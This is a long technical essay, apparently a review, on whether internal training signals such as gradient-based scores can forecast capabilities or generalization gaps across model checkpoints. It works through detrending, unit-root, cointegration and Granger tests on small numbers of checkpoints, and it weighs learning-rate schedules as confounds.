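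Some of Li and colleagues' comparisons count against a shared curve as the explanation for their results. They tested a coarser measure that records only how each probe's gradient is divided among whole groups of weights. It comes from the same gradients at the same checkpoints, yet its mean correlation with the gap is 0.538 in levels, 0.388 after linear detrending and 0.200 between changes. So the trend in training doesn't make every summary of the gradients track the gap closely. The averages also combine tasks with very different correlations. For Qwen3 on BoolQ, the correlation between changes is 0.781, but on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, it is 0.114 and positive in only three of five runs.

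The agreement between runs makes independent random drift a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out a curve shared by all the runs. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 90 runs are independent.

### Changing the gradients directly

Detrending can only use the variation a run happens to contain. Li and colleagues also created their own variation with artificial data and a pretrained image network. Each artificial example combined features common to its class, features shared by groups of various sizes, and a private feature that no other example had. When they raised the private feature's share from 30% to 70%, the final accuracy gap rose from 18.5 to 52.7 percentage points.

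These runs include a correlation that clearly does not hold after detrending. Besides the accuracy gap, Li and colleagues recorded the gap in cross-entropy, a loss that depends on how much probability the model assigns to the right answer.

| Target, in 15 runs on artificial data | Levels | Linear trend removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 0.887 (15 positive) | 0.552 (13 positive) |
| Cross-entropy gap | 0.830 (15 positive) | −0.145 (6 positive) |

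Nobody could have told from the levels which of these two associations would remain after removing the time trend. Li and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that the cross-entropy gap can widen when the model becomes more confident, even if its predictions don't change, and they didn't design D to follow confidence.

For the intervention, they altered the gradients during training. They kept the sign of every example's gradient but moved its size at each weight towards the average for the batch, the group of examples processed together:

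new size = (1 − α) × own size + α × batch average

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 all the examples in a batch push equally hard on any given weight. Li and colleagues saved the model before training and when its training accuracy first reached 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. They started four branches from each saved state, with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and trained each for 150 updates on the same data in the same order. They repeated this for 12 combinations of batch size and private share, for 240 branches in all.

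| Training accuracy at the start | Median change in the accuracy gap at α = 1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Before training | −0.53 |
| 50% | −3.65 |
| 75% | −7.30 |
| 87.5% | −11.79 |
| 93.75% | −4.91 |

This is better evidence that differences between gradients affect the gap than any of the detrended correlations. The branches start from the same weights and receive the same number of updates, so training time cannot explain why their gaps differ. The effect is also largest in the later stages, as the theory predicts. But it depends heavily on the full dose. For branches that started at 87.5%, the median change was about one point at both α = 0.25 and α = 0.5.

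The intervention also slowed learning. In five runs that started at 75% training accuracy, the gap shrank by 4.46 points on average. Training accuracy was 5.44 points lower than in the unaltered branches, and validation accuracy was 0.99 points lower. The gap therefore narrowed because the model learned its training examples less well, and almost any way of slowing learning might have done the same. Adding branches with a lower learning rate, stopped at the same training accuracy, would help to separate the intervention's specific effect from the effect of slower learning.

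The intervention equalized the gradients used in each update rather than setting D directly. Li and colleagues then measured D on the resulting model with ordinary gradients. D was lower than in the unaltered branch in 51 of 60 comparisons, but a version of the measure that keeps the size of the gradients was higher in 56 of 60. The fall in D fits the theory, but slower learning might also explain it. The causal evidence for the 90 language-model runs is indirect because Li and colleagues did not intervene in any of them.

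### Choosing a different trend

The invented run gave a correlation of 0 after linear detrending, but that result depends on fitting the trend with a straight line. The table shows the other corrections applied to the same eight checkpoints. The last column gives the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level, assuming that what remains after each correction is independent between checkpoints.

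| Correction | r | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.707 |
| Linear trend | 0 | 0.754 |
| Quadratic trend | 0.55 | 0.811 |
| Logarithmic trend | 0.97 | 0.754 |
| First differences | 0 | 0.754 |

Removing a logarithmic trend leaves a very strong association (0.97) between the signal and the score, but removing a linear trend leaves none. The linear trend is the better choice here because it explains 99% of the variance in each series, while the logarithmic trend explains 96% for the signal and 90% for the score. Both series climb steadily, so a curve that flattens leaves a similar bend in both sets of residuals, and that bend produces the association. With noisier data, the two trends could fit almost equally well and still give different answers.

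The choice matters even more when checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Pythia's first 11 checkpoints all fall within the first 512 of 143,000 steps, less than 0.4% of the run. A linear trend in steps has almost the same value at all of them, so any rapid early growth stays in the residuals. On an axis of log steps, the same checkpoints cover about half the range, and a fitted line can remove much of that growth. Trying both and reporting the stronger result raises the chance of a false positive.

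The thresholds rise because fitting a linear trend uses up one degree of freedom and fitting a quadratic uses up two. Differencing also uses up one, because eight checkpoints give only seven changes. Extra controls can determine whether a result is significant. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* reports a partial correlation of 0.692 with two controls, which has a p-value of 0.057. An ordinary correlation of the same size over ten checkpoints would have a p-value of about 0.027.

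### Noise and false patterns

Differencing doesn't require choosing a curve to fit, which is partly why *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends it. The study examined real training curves from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and found that differencing removed most of their dependence on time.

Differencing magnifies measurement noise. If each score has an independent error with variance σ², the difference between two scores has an error variance of 2σ². Differencing also usually shrinks the real variation, because a steady rise in the scores contributes nothing to the variation in their changes.

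Suppose the invented run's scores were exact, and a less reliable test added independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The variance of the eight scores is about 132, so an error variance of 4 would barely affect the correlation between scores. But the variance of the seven changes is only 2.3, and their error variance would be 8. Even a signal that followed the true changes perfectly would correlate with the measured changes at only about 0.47, below the threshold of 0.754. A weak correlation between changes may therefore mean only that the test was too noisy. Comparing checkpoints further apart, as Li and colleagues did with their one-epoch changes, allows more real change to accumulate between measurements.

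Subtracting a fitted line avoids this problem, but it can create patterns in a series that has no trend to remove. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that a random walk appears to move in cycles after linear detrending. The typical cycle lasts 0.83 times the length of the series. That would be about eight epochs in a ten-epoch run, and a researcher could easily mistake such a cycle for a phase of learning.

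In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (1983), Nelson and Kang found that a straight line explains about 44% of the variance in a random walk that has no trend, and that pairs of walks still correlate spuriously after detrending. This effect is moderate with only eight checkpoints. If the steps are normally distributed, the standard deviation of r between two unrelated walks is about 0.53 before detrending and 0.46 afterwards, compared with 0.41 for detrended independent values. With more checkpoints, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero for independent values but not for detrended walks.

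Pollock objects in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics* that this argument applies only if the series really is a random walk. Economic series have floors and ceilings, so their cycles may be real. Accuracy scores are also bounded, so the objection is reasonable here. A unit-root test can help decide whether to subtract a linear trend or take differences, but it needs far more than eight observations to be reliable.

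### Removing a real link

Subtracting a time trend can also remove the connection that a researcher is looking for. Suppose the signal in the invented run measures a growing circuit, and that circuit produces the capability. If the circuit grows steadily, its growth looks like a time trend, and subtracting the line leaves only 1% of the signal's variation. The residuals are no larger than one unit, and rounding alone could account for much of the remaining variation.

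The residuals have zero correlation, so these eight checkpoints contain no evidence for the signal beyond what the step counter already provides. The signal could still be useful, because with five degrees of freedom, a zero correlation is compatible with true correlations anywhere between about −0.75 and 0.75.

More flexible trends make over-correction more likely. Pollock advises economists to keep the trend as stiff as possible, because a flexible one absorbs part of the fluctuations they want to study. Pollock would let the trend bend only at a structural break, an abrupt change such as a war or a financial crisis. This exception could be harmful for a capability monitor, because a sudden rise in the score may be the event the monitor is supposed to detect. A trend that bends to follow the rise will leave little of it in the residuals.

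A run with uneven learning would be more informative than another correction to a smooth run. If progress on a task stalled halfway through training and then resumed, a signal that measured the underlying circuit should also stall and resume, while a signal that merely grew with training would keep rising.

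## Cointegration and Granger tests on eight checkpoints

Like a researcher with a single training run, economists usually have only one history to study, and they have developed two kinds of test for series that trend. A cointegration test checks whether two wandering series keep a fixed relationship. A Granger test checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. A positive result on either test would be better evidence for a monitor than a correlation between the levels of the two series. Eight checkpoints are enough to calculate both tests, but too few for the results to mean much.

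### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Both tests depend on whether the effect of a shock to a series fades or lasts. Suppose a bad batch of data lowers a capability score by 3 points. If the score gradually returns to its usual level, the series is stationary, meaning that its average, its variance and its dependence on its own past stay the same over time. If it never recovers those 3 points, the series has a unit root, as every random walk does.

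The Dickey–Fuller test looks for a unit root by regressing each change on the level before it:

Δyₜ = a + γyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here Δyₜ is the change from checkpoint t − 1 to checkpoint t, a is a constant and εₜ is a new random shock. The coefficient γ measures whether a high value tends to be followed by a fall. It is 0 in a random walk, which has no such tendency, and negative in a stationary series, where a fraction φ = 1 + γ of each shock carries over to the next checkpoint. If the series might be rising along a fixed line, the regression also needs a term for time.

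The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error. It is calculated like an ordinary t statistic but has a different distribution. *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests* (MacKinnon, 2010) uses simulations to find the correct thresholds and fits formulas that give them for any sample size. With a time term, the 5% threshold is −3.41 for a long series and about −4.35 for the seven changes between eight checkpoints. The −4.35 is an extrapolation, because the shortest series used to fit the formula had 20 changes.

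In the invented run, the statistic is −2.19 for the score and −0.96 for the signal, so the test doesn't reject a unit root in either. Both series look much more like steady trends than random walks, but the test is too weak to distinguish the two.

Arltová and Fedorová (2016), in *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, measured this weakness by generating thousands of stationary series and counting how often each test recognized them. With 25 observations, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test recognized about 70% at best, when φ, the fraction of each value carried over to the next, was near zero. Once φ passed 0.3, it recognized fewer than half. The Phillips–Perron test recognized over 80% at low φ, but two newer tests stayed below 40%.

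"Augmented" means the regression includes earlier changes to allow for correlated shocks. Arltová and Fedorová cite a rule for the maximum number of earlier changes to consider, 12 × (T/100)^¼, where T is the length of the series. For eight checkpoints, the maximum is six, which would leave one usable observation.

Another option is the KPSS test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the series is stationary, and checks for evidence against it. *Causal-Audit* (2026), a framework for checking data before a causal analysis, uses both tests and also searches for structural breaks. With a short series, both tests may fail to reject their starting assumptions, even though those assumptions contradict each other.

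### The Engle–Granger test by hand

Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if some linear combination of them is stationary. Independent random walks are not cointegrated, and they drift apart without limit. But if one growing circuit determines both the signal and the score, each can wander while the distance between them stays bounded.

The Engle–Granger test looks for such a combination in two steps. The first is an ordinary regression of the score y on the signal x, and the second is a Dickey–Fuller regression on its residuals z:

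yₜ = a + bxₜ + zₜ

Δzₜ = γzₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The question is whether the score tends to return to the level that the signal implies. For the invented run, the first regression gives a slope of 630/382, or about 1.65, and an intercept of about −7.96. The residuals are:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 2.47 | −1.13 | −1.08 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.92 | −0.87 | 2.83 |

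Regressing the seven changes in the residuals on the residuals before them gives γ = −1.14 with a standard error of 0.44. The statistic is therefore about −2.6. MacKinnon's 5% threshold for two series is

−3.336 − 6.110/T − 6.823/T²

where T is the number of changes. It approaches −3.34 in long series, but for T = 7 it is about −4.35, again by extrapolation. These thresholds are stricter than those for a single series of the same kind because the first regression chooses the slope that keeps the residuals small, which makes them look more stable than they are.

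The test does not reject the null hypothesis of no cointegration. MacKinnon notes that the statistic depends on which series is the dependent variable. Regressing the signal on the score instead gives −2.92, still well short of the threshold.

We can infer very little from this failure to reject about whether the two series are linked, because the test is weak. The estimate of −1.14 for γ is far from 0, its value under a unit root, and means that a gap between the score and its implied level disappears by the next checkpoint and even slightly reverses. Yet to reach the threshold, the estimate would need a standard error of 0.26 instead of 0.44. The result is therefore not evidence against the monitor.

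Johansen's test instead models the series together and estimates how many independent linear combinations of them are stationary. It can handle more than two series and doesn't require choosing one as the dependent variable. But it has to estimate a system of equations, so it is even less suitable for eight checkpoints.

### Cointegration between fixed trends

More checkpoints would help with the low power, but not with the fact that cointegration is about random drift, while the invented run looks like two fixed trends. Its fitted lines rise by 3 per checkpoint for the signal and 5 for the score, so subtracting 5/3 of the signal from the score cancels the trends and leaves a constant plus any noise.

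Any two straight trends with stationary noise around them will also make the Engle–Granger test reject the null of no cointegration if the run is long enough, even if the two quantities are unrelated. Even the checkpoint number would pass. In the invented run, replacing the signal with the checkpoint number gives a statistic of −2.83, slightly stronger than the signal's −2.6.

MacKinnon also warns that the usual thresholds can mislead when the series drift in a particular direction. The standard remedy is to add a time trend to the first regression, which moves the threshold for T = 7 to about −5.39. In the invented run, this gives the signal a coefficient of exactly 0, because the detrended series are uncorrelated. The second step then tests only whether the score is stationary around its own trend, so even a highly significant result would not support the monitor.

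A researcher should therefore decide whether the trends are random or fixed before testing for cointegration, and eight checkpoints cannot settle that.

### Which series adjusts

If two series are cointegrated, at least one of them must respond when they move apart. An error-correction model describes the response:

Δyₜ = a + λzₜ₋₁ + cΔxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The coefficient λ is the share of the previous gap that the score closes by the next checkpoint. It enters with a minus sign because a score that is too high should fall. The term in Δx allows for short-term effects of the signal. A second equation of the same form describes how the signal responds.

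Cointegration alone does not show which series leads. Zapata and Rambaldi (1996), in *Monte Carlo Evidence on Cointegration and Causation*, recall Granger's result that cointegration implies predictive causality in at least one direction. If only the signal adjusts to deviations from their long-run relationship, it follows the score and is no use as an early warning.

For the invented run, dropping the short-term term to save a degree of freedom gives λ = −0.77 for the score, with a t statistic of −1.70. An ordinary t test with five degrees of freedom would require 2.57 in absolute value. Tests of cointegration based on λ need stricter thresholds, which *Distributions of error correction tests for cointegration* (Ericsson and MacKinnon, 2002) provides for small samples. The signal's adjustment has a t statistic of only 1.16, so we cannot tell from the data which series adjusts, or whether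 either does.

### What a Granger test has left

A Granger test compares two forecasts of the score. One uses only earlier scores, and the other adds earlier signal readings:

yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + … + cₚxₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

Here p is the number of lags, or how many checkpoints back the equation looks. The question is whether someone who already knew the earlier scores would forecast the next one better by also knowing the earlier signal. If not, all the c coefficients are zero. The test compares the squared errors of the two regressions:

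F = ((S₀ − S₁)/p) / (S₁/d)

S₀ is the sum of squared errors without the signal, S₁ is the sum with it, and d is the degrees of freedom. "Granger causality" means that the signal helps predict the score, but it doesn't establish that changing the signal would change the score.

The first p checkpoints have no complete set of lags, so T checkpoints provide T − p observations. The equation has 2p + 1 coefficients, which leaves T − 3p − 1 degrees of freedom, so each extra lag removes three. The table shows these values for eight checkpoints. Predicting from the earlier scores alone leaves some error, and the last column gives the share of that error the signal would have to explain for the result to be significant.

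| Test | Observations | Coefficients | Degrees of freedom | 5% threshold for F | Share to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lag | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7.71 | 66% |
| 2 lags | 6 | 5 | 1 | 199.5 | 99.75% |
| 3 lags | 5 | 7 | none | – | – |
| 1 lag, plus 1 untested lag | 6 | 5 | 1 | 161.4 | 99.4% |

With one lag, adding the signal reduces the sum of squared errors in the invented run from 14.46 to 10.15. This gives an F of 1.70, well below the critical value of 7.71. Replacing the signal with the checkpoint number gives an F of 5.28, which isn't significant either, but the checkpoint number again does better than the signal.

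The result with two lags is stranger. The regression finds this equation:

scoreₜ = −110 − 10 × scoreₜ₋₁ − scoreₜ₋₂ + 20 × signalₜ₋₁

The equation reproduces the scores at checkpoints 3 to 8 exactly. At checkpoint 8, for example, it gives −110 − 390 − 34 + 580 = 46. The errors are all zero, so calculating F means dividing by zero, and the signal would pass the test at any threshold. But the equation is nonsense, because it forecasts that the score will fall from 46% to 11% at checkpoint 9. The fit is perfect partly because the invented numbers happen to be tidy, but an equation with five coefficients can come close to fitting almost any six observations.

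### False findings between trending series

Even with plenty of degrees of freedom, the usual thresholds assume that the series are stationary. Maekawa and He (2001), in *On spurious Granger causality*, derived the distribution of the F statistic for independent series and checked it by simulation. If one or both series are non-stationary, the test often indicates causality that isn't there, much as regressions between random walks produce spurious relationships.

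*Spurious Granger Causalities in Integrated Autoregressive Moving Average Processes* shows that when both series have unit roots, the F statistic has a non-standard distribution but doesn't grow indefinitely. When one series has a unit root and the other follows a fixed trend, F keeps growing as observations accumulate. A training run could easily produce that combination, since an internal measure might rise along a smooth curve set by the optimizer while a benchmark score drifts unpredictably. Saving more checkpoints would then make the false result look stronger.

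First working out how many unit roots there are and whether the series are cointegrated may not avoid the problem, because the correct procedure depends on facts about unit roots that a researcher would have to establish with the weak tests described above. Toda and Phillips (1993), in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, studied when the standard test is valid for the levels of such series and called their results for unrestricted models "not encouraging".

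*Statistical inference in vector autoregressions with possibly integrated processes* (Toda and Yamamoto, 1995) proposes a correction that doesn't require those facts. The analyst chooses p lags as usual, adds one more for a possible unit root, and tests only the first p coefficients on the signal. The extra lag absorbs the non-standard behaviour, so the tested coefficients have their usual distribution in large samples.

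For eight checkpoints and p = 1, this requires fitting the two-lag equation and testing one coefficient, which leaves one degree of freedom (last row of the table). Researchers usually compare the Toda–Yamamoto statistic with a large-sample threshold, which is 3.84 for a single coefficient. With one degree of freedom, F would exceed 3.84 by chance about 30% of the time, even if the errors were normal and all other assumptions held.

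Specialists disagree about whether to use the correction. Estima, a publisher of econometrics software, calls it "simply bad statistics". It argues that a true test of Granger causality has to cover every lag, and that a real effect can shift onto the untested lag and go unnoticed. Bauer and Maynard (2010), in *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing*, defend an extended version of the approach because it works for many kinds of persistent series without requiring analysts to identify which kind they have.

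Zapata and Rambaldi's simulations support parts of both positions. They compared the Toda–Yamamoto test with two tests based on error-correction models, using 1,000 artificial samples at each of five lengths from 25 to 400 observations. In small samples, all three tests had the wrong false alarm rate, and the Toda–Yamamoto test was generally the weakest. In one model, it needed at least 100 observations to detect a real effect well.

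The extra lag helped when the researcher had chosen too few lags. In one model with a missing lag, the error-correction tests falsely detected an effect 63% of the time, even in large samples, compared with 4.8% for Toda–Yamamoto. Eight checkpoints are barely enough to fit one lag, so there is a serious risk of leaving out a necessary one.

Resampling can improve the false alarm rate. Mantalos (2000) compared several Granger tests on series with unit roots and found that the standard test performed badly in small and medium samples, while a bootstrap version did best in almost all situations. This kind of bootstrap generates new series from a fitted model in which the signal has no effect, so it preserves the dependence between neighbouring values that ordinary resampling destroys. Dufour and Jouini (2003) use a simulation method that controls the false alarm rate exactly if the assumed type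 of model is right. Neither method adds information, so with four degrees of freedom a test can have a correct false alarm rate and still miss most real effects.

### Uneven gaps and skipped checkpoints

A lag in these equations is one checkpoint, however much training that covers. Xun's eight Pythia checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, doubling up to 64,000, and then 143,000. The first lag covers 1,000 steps and the last covers 79,000, but a Granger test would give both the same coefficient. One check in *Causal-Audit* divides the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is 0 for evenly spaced data and about 1.3 for these checkpoints.

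The checkpoints are nearly evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, so each lag means roughly a doubling of training. This scale is reasonable if the capability develops in proportion to log steps. It is less helpful for a monitor that should give 5,000 steps' notice, since the same lag would give a short warning early in the run and a very long one later. Interpolating the missing checkpoints would be worse, because each interpolated value would depend on the next real checkpoint, which would leak future information into the forecast.

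Wide gaps between checkpoints can also hide the order of events. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) uses ten logarithmically spaced checkpoints from each of three language models with about a billion weights each. It tracks the formation of induction heads, parts of the network that continue a repeated sequence, and the spread of attention sinks, heads that direct much of their attention to the start of the text. In Pythia 1B, both first appear at the checkpoint after 6 billion tokens, but the paper notes that they could be separate transitions that more closely spaced checkpoints would distinguish. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads acting as attention sinks rises from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens.

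If a signal leads a capability by 2,000 steps and the checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, both changes will usually fall in the same interval. A Granger test uses only earlier checkpoints to predict each value, so it will probably miss the lead. The correlation between their levels will be high, but it would also be high if the capability came first.

Measurement noise can cause the opposite error. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) give general conditions under which added noise or filtering creates Granger causality between series that had none. Suppose the signal and the score both reflect the same underlying skill at the same time, but the score comes from a small, noisy benchmark. The last signal reading is then a better guide to the model's current skill than the last score. Adding the signal improves the forecast of the next score, so the signal passes the Granger test even though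 it never changed before the score did. The signal might still be useful as a more precise measurement of the skill, but not as an early warning.

### A driver outside the equation

A signal can also improve forecasts because something else affects both series at different speeds. Suppose developers switch to cleaner training data halfway through a run. An internal measure based on gradients might respond within a few hundred steps, while the score improves over the next 20,000. The signal would predict the score even if it did not cause the improvement.

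Anderson (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Granger*, stresses that Granger causality depends on which variables the analysis includes. Adding an omitted variable that drives both series can make an apparent effect disappear. If a monitor only has to predict, omitting that variable does no harm as long as the variable behaves the same way in the next run. If a different data schedule changes the variable's behavior, the forecast may fail.

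Including the driver adds a coefficient for each lag. With eight checkpoints and one lag, that reduces the degrees of freedom from four to three. There are many plausible drivers, such as the learning rate, the data mixture and the overall loss, and including three would leave one degree of freedom.

### A test on 60 checkpoints

Granger tests are rare in research on neural-network training. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, Xu (2026) applied them to a single training run of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using 60 checkpoints saved 200 steps apart. The variable to be predicted was validation loss, the model's error on text outside its training data, rather than a capability.

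The internal measure describes how the weights move. Subtracting each checkpoint from the next gives 59 updates. For each window of consecutive updates, Xu found the main directions of movement, ranked them by how much of the movement they accounted for, and divided the size of the third by that of the fourth. A high ratio means three directions stand out from the rest. The table gives the results for three window lengths, with the share of the remaining error in each series that the other series explained.

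| Updates in window | Ratio predicts loss | Loss predicts ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | p = 0.046 (13.4%) | p = 1.7 × 10⁻¹² (71.7%) |
| 20 | p = 0.002 (23.8%) | p = 0.093 (24.8%) |
| 30 | p = 0.032 (44.4%) | p = 0.003 (28.6%) |

With short windows, the loss seems to lead the ratio. With windows of 20 updates, only the ratio is a significant predictor, and Xu concludes that the direction reverses because longer windows include more of the run's history. With 30 updates, both are significant predictors, and the loss again has the smaller p-value.

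The reversal at 20 updates is less clear than the p-values suggest, because each series explains about a quarter of the other's remaining error. The p-values differ because the two tests use different numbers of lags. With 40 windows of this length, the formula T − 3p − 1 gives 36 degrees of freedom for one lag and 27 for four. Xu's reported F statistics, 11.2 and 2.22, match one lag for the ratio predicting the loss and four lags for the loss predicting the ratio. At 30 updates, the lags appear to be reversed, with four for the ratio and one for the loss. Xu doesn't explain the choice of lags, and using the same number in both directions might have given a different answer.

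Several features of the data could also produce false findings. Neighbouring windows of 20 updates share 19 of them, which makes the ratio resemble Yule's smooth series. Xu chose this ratio because it correlated most strongly with the loss in the same run, out of all the ratios between neighbouring directions. At step 17,800, the training data changed from one collection of web text to another. The loss fell from 3.291 to 3.162 in that interval, more than half of its total fall from 3.333 to 3.095. The ratio dropped sharply at the same point, so one outside event caused a large movement in both series.

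The relationship between them also changed during training. Over windows of 10 updates, the correlation was about −0.95 before the switch, 0.83 after it and −0.75 once the model began to overfit. A Granger test with fixed coefficients averages over these phases. Xu advises caution about the p-values because the tests have limited power with about 50 observations. Xu also acknowledges that at this scale the ratio has no practical advantage over measuring the loss directly.

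### Hundreds of checkpoints, or many runs

These tests are more likely to work with a long, evenly spaced record. Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints would leave 130 degrees of freedom for a Granger test with four lags. That is enough to include a few possible drivers, compare several lag lengths and look for breaks. A researcher could also fit the equation on the first part of the run and test its forecasts on the rest.

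When there isn't enough data to set some aside, Ashley and Tsang propose testing on every observation, but forecasting each one with a model that was not fitted to it. In their simulations, this method had somewhat less power than the ordinary F test, though they consider the loss manageable. The method would guard against equations like the one that fitted the invented run perfectly.

For slow movements, the length of the run matters more than the number of checkpoints. Saving checkpoints more often helps less than the added observations suggest, because each one is much more like the one before. Suppose 30% of a shock is left after 10,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, φ is 0.3. With one every 1,000 steps, φ is the tenth root of 0.3, or about 0.89. In Arltová and Fedorová's simulations with 100 observations, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test identified nearly every stationary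 series up to a φ of 0.6 but became less reliable at higher values.

Repeated runs provide more degrees of freedom. Ten runs with eight checkpoints each give 70 observations, because the one-lag equation can't predict the first checkpoint of a run. If the equation has the same two slopes in every run but a separate constant for each run, it uses 12 degrees of freedom and leaves 58, compared with four for a single run. Each checkpoint can also have its own constant, shared by all the runs, which uses six more. Those constants remove a common time trend of any shape, so there is no need to choose between a linear, quadratic or logarithmic trend. The test is then whether a run whose signal is unusually high for that stage of training tends to have an unusually high score at the next checkpoint.

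The pooled estimate is biased when the runs are short, because each run's constant partly absorbs the persistence of its scores. If the true carry-over from one score to the next were 0.5, seven transitions per run would give an estimate of about 0.26, however many runs there were. Econometricians have corrections for this bias. The assumption of equal slopes is harder to justify if the runs differ in size or training data, and the figure of 52 remaining degrees of freedom depends on the ten runs being independent.

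## An internal score against the learning rate: ten checkpoints of one run

In the invented run, the checkpoint number usually did slightly better than the signal. In real runs, the learning rate is a more important baseline. It scales every change to the weights, and developers choose its schedule before training begins, so a monitor that only reflects the schedule adds no information beyond the configuration file.

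*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie, Chen and Han, November 2026) proposes an internal score and, in its appendices, compares it with the learning rate. The comparison uses ten checkpoints, one every 500 steps, from a single run of a language model with 77 million weights. The score correlates with the outcome it is meant to predict, but the learning rate correlates with that outcome much more strongly.

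### Training two nearly identical copies

The outcome is how much training amplifies a tiny disturbance. Liu and colleagues load a checkpoint twice, make a random change of about one part in 100,000 to one copy, and train both copies on the same batches in the same order. Depending on the trial, they change either the weights or one of the two running averages that the optimizer, AdamW, keeps of past gradients and their squares. After 200 steps they calculate the separation, which is the distance between the two copies' updates divided by the size of the unaltered copy's update.

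After altering the weights at step 2,000, the separation reached 0.960, so the updates differed by almost the full size of an update. At step 4,000, it reached only 0.039. After 1,000 steps, the copies from step 2,000 differed on the most likely next token in about 27% of cases, and those from step 4,000 in 1% to 1.5%.

This outcome is not a capability. One alteration at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but accuracy stayed at 56.0% because as many answers became right as became wrong. A developer could take a high score as a warning that small disturbances matter at this point in training, but not as a sign that the model is acquiring a skill. The statistical problem is still the same as for a capability monitor, as it was with the accuracy gap in the fine-tuning runs.

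The score estimates the amplification without training any copies. It follows a very small change in the weights through the optimizer's equations and measures its size, N, in three parts:

N² = (change in weights)² + (change in update)² + (change in step scaling)²

The first two parts are relative to the size of the weights and of the update. The third is the change in the logarithm of the factor by which AdamW scales each weight's step. The calculation makes three passes over the same batch, shrinking the change back to a standard size after each one. The score is one third of the natural logarithm of N after the last pass. It is 1.116 at step 2,000, where the last pass enlarged the change about 28-fold, and 0.163 at step 4,000, where the enlargement was about 1.6-fold. Calculating the score takes about as long as 14 training steps.

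### The schedule as the first rival

The learning rate in this run rose to its peak over the first 1,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. These settings imply the following values at the ten checkpoints, in units of 0.0001.

| Step | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

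Liu and colleagues averaged the outcomes at each checkpoint and correlated the averages with the score and several simpler quantities. Growth is the rate at which the logarithm of the separation rises while the two copies train.

| Quantity at the checkpoint | Correlation with final separation | Correlation with growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity score | 0.640 | 0.731 |
| Learning rate | 0.984 | 0.872 |
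| Size of the update | 0.979 | 0.892 |
| Size of the gradient | −0.229 | −0.177 |

The score's correlation with final separation just passes the 5% significance threshold of 0.632 for ten observations. A paper reporting only this correlation could have presented it as a success. But the score explains 41% of the variance in final separation, while the learning rate explains 97%.

The learning rate probably helps cause the separation. At each step, the optimizer multiplies the difference between the two updates by the learning rate and adds the result to the difference between the weights. That changes the next gradients and therefore the next updates. The learning rate also appears in the equations behind the score, so the score and the learning rate are bound to be related.

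Liu and colleagues argue that sensitivity doesn't follow a fixed schedule, because the highest- and lowest-scoring checkpoints come at different steps in runs with different seeds. But the separations at those checkpoints are close to what we would expect from the learning rate alone, assuming all three runs used the schedule above.

| Seed | Highest-scoring step | Learning rate | Separation | Lowest-scoring step | Learning rate | Separation |
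|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 6.9 | 0.960 | 4,000 | 1.9 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 7.7 | 0.957 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 3,500 | 3.0 | 0.236 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.022 |

The third seed's highest-scoring checkpoint comes late, when the learning rate is less than half what it was at the other two seeds' highest-scoring checkpoints, and its separation is about a quarter of theirs. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the learning rate reduced by a fifth and still found a large contrast, 0.783 against 0.160. This doesn't rule out the learning rate either, because scaling the whole schedule preserves its shape.

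Many other internal measures could follow the schedule. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, explains one example. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, while the gradient updates enlarge them. In layers followed by normalization, which cancels the overall scale of a layer's output, the gradient is at right angles to the weights. An update then adds γ²‖g‖² to the squared size of the weights, and weight decay removes about 2λγ‖x‖², where γ is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay, g the gradient and x the weights. The two balance when

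‖g‖ / ‖x‖ = √(2λ/γ)

If the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, the ratio at which they balance rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, regardless of what the model has learned. In Defazio's run of a model with 120 million weights, the gradient more than doubled in size towards the end. Reducing the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate removed most of the rise. A monitor based on gradient size would have risen late in that run along with any capability still improving. The effect takes time to appear, and Defazio didn't see it in runs of 10 billion tokens. The run in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* used under 0.7 billion, which may be why gradient size is only weakly correlated with the outcome there.

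Across the ten checkpoints above, the learning rate has a correlation of −0.82 with the step number, so removing a straight-line trend in the step number would leave about a third of the learning rate's variance. An analysis that controls only for the step, as *Model-Centric Diagnostics* does, could therefore still reflect the effect of a learning-rate schedule like this one.

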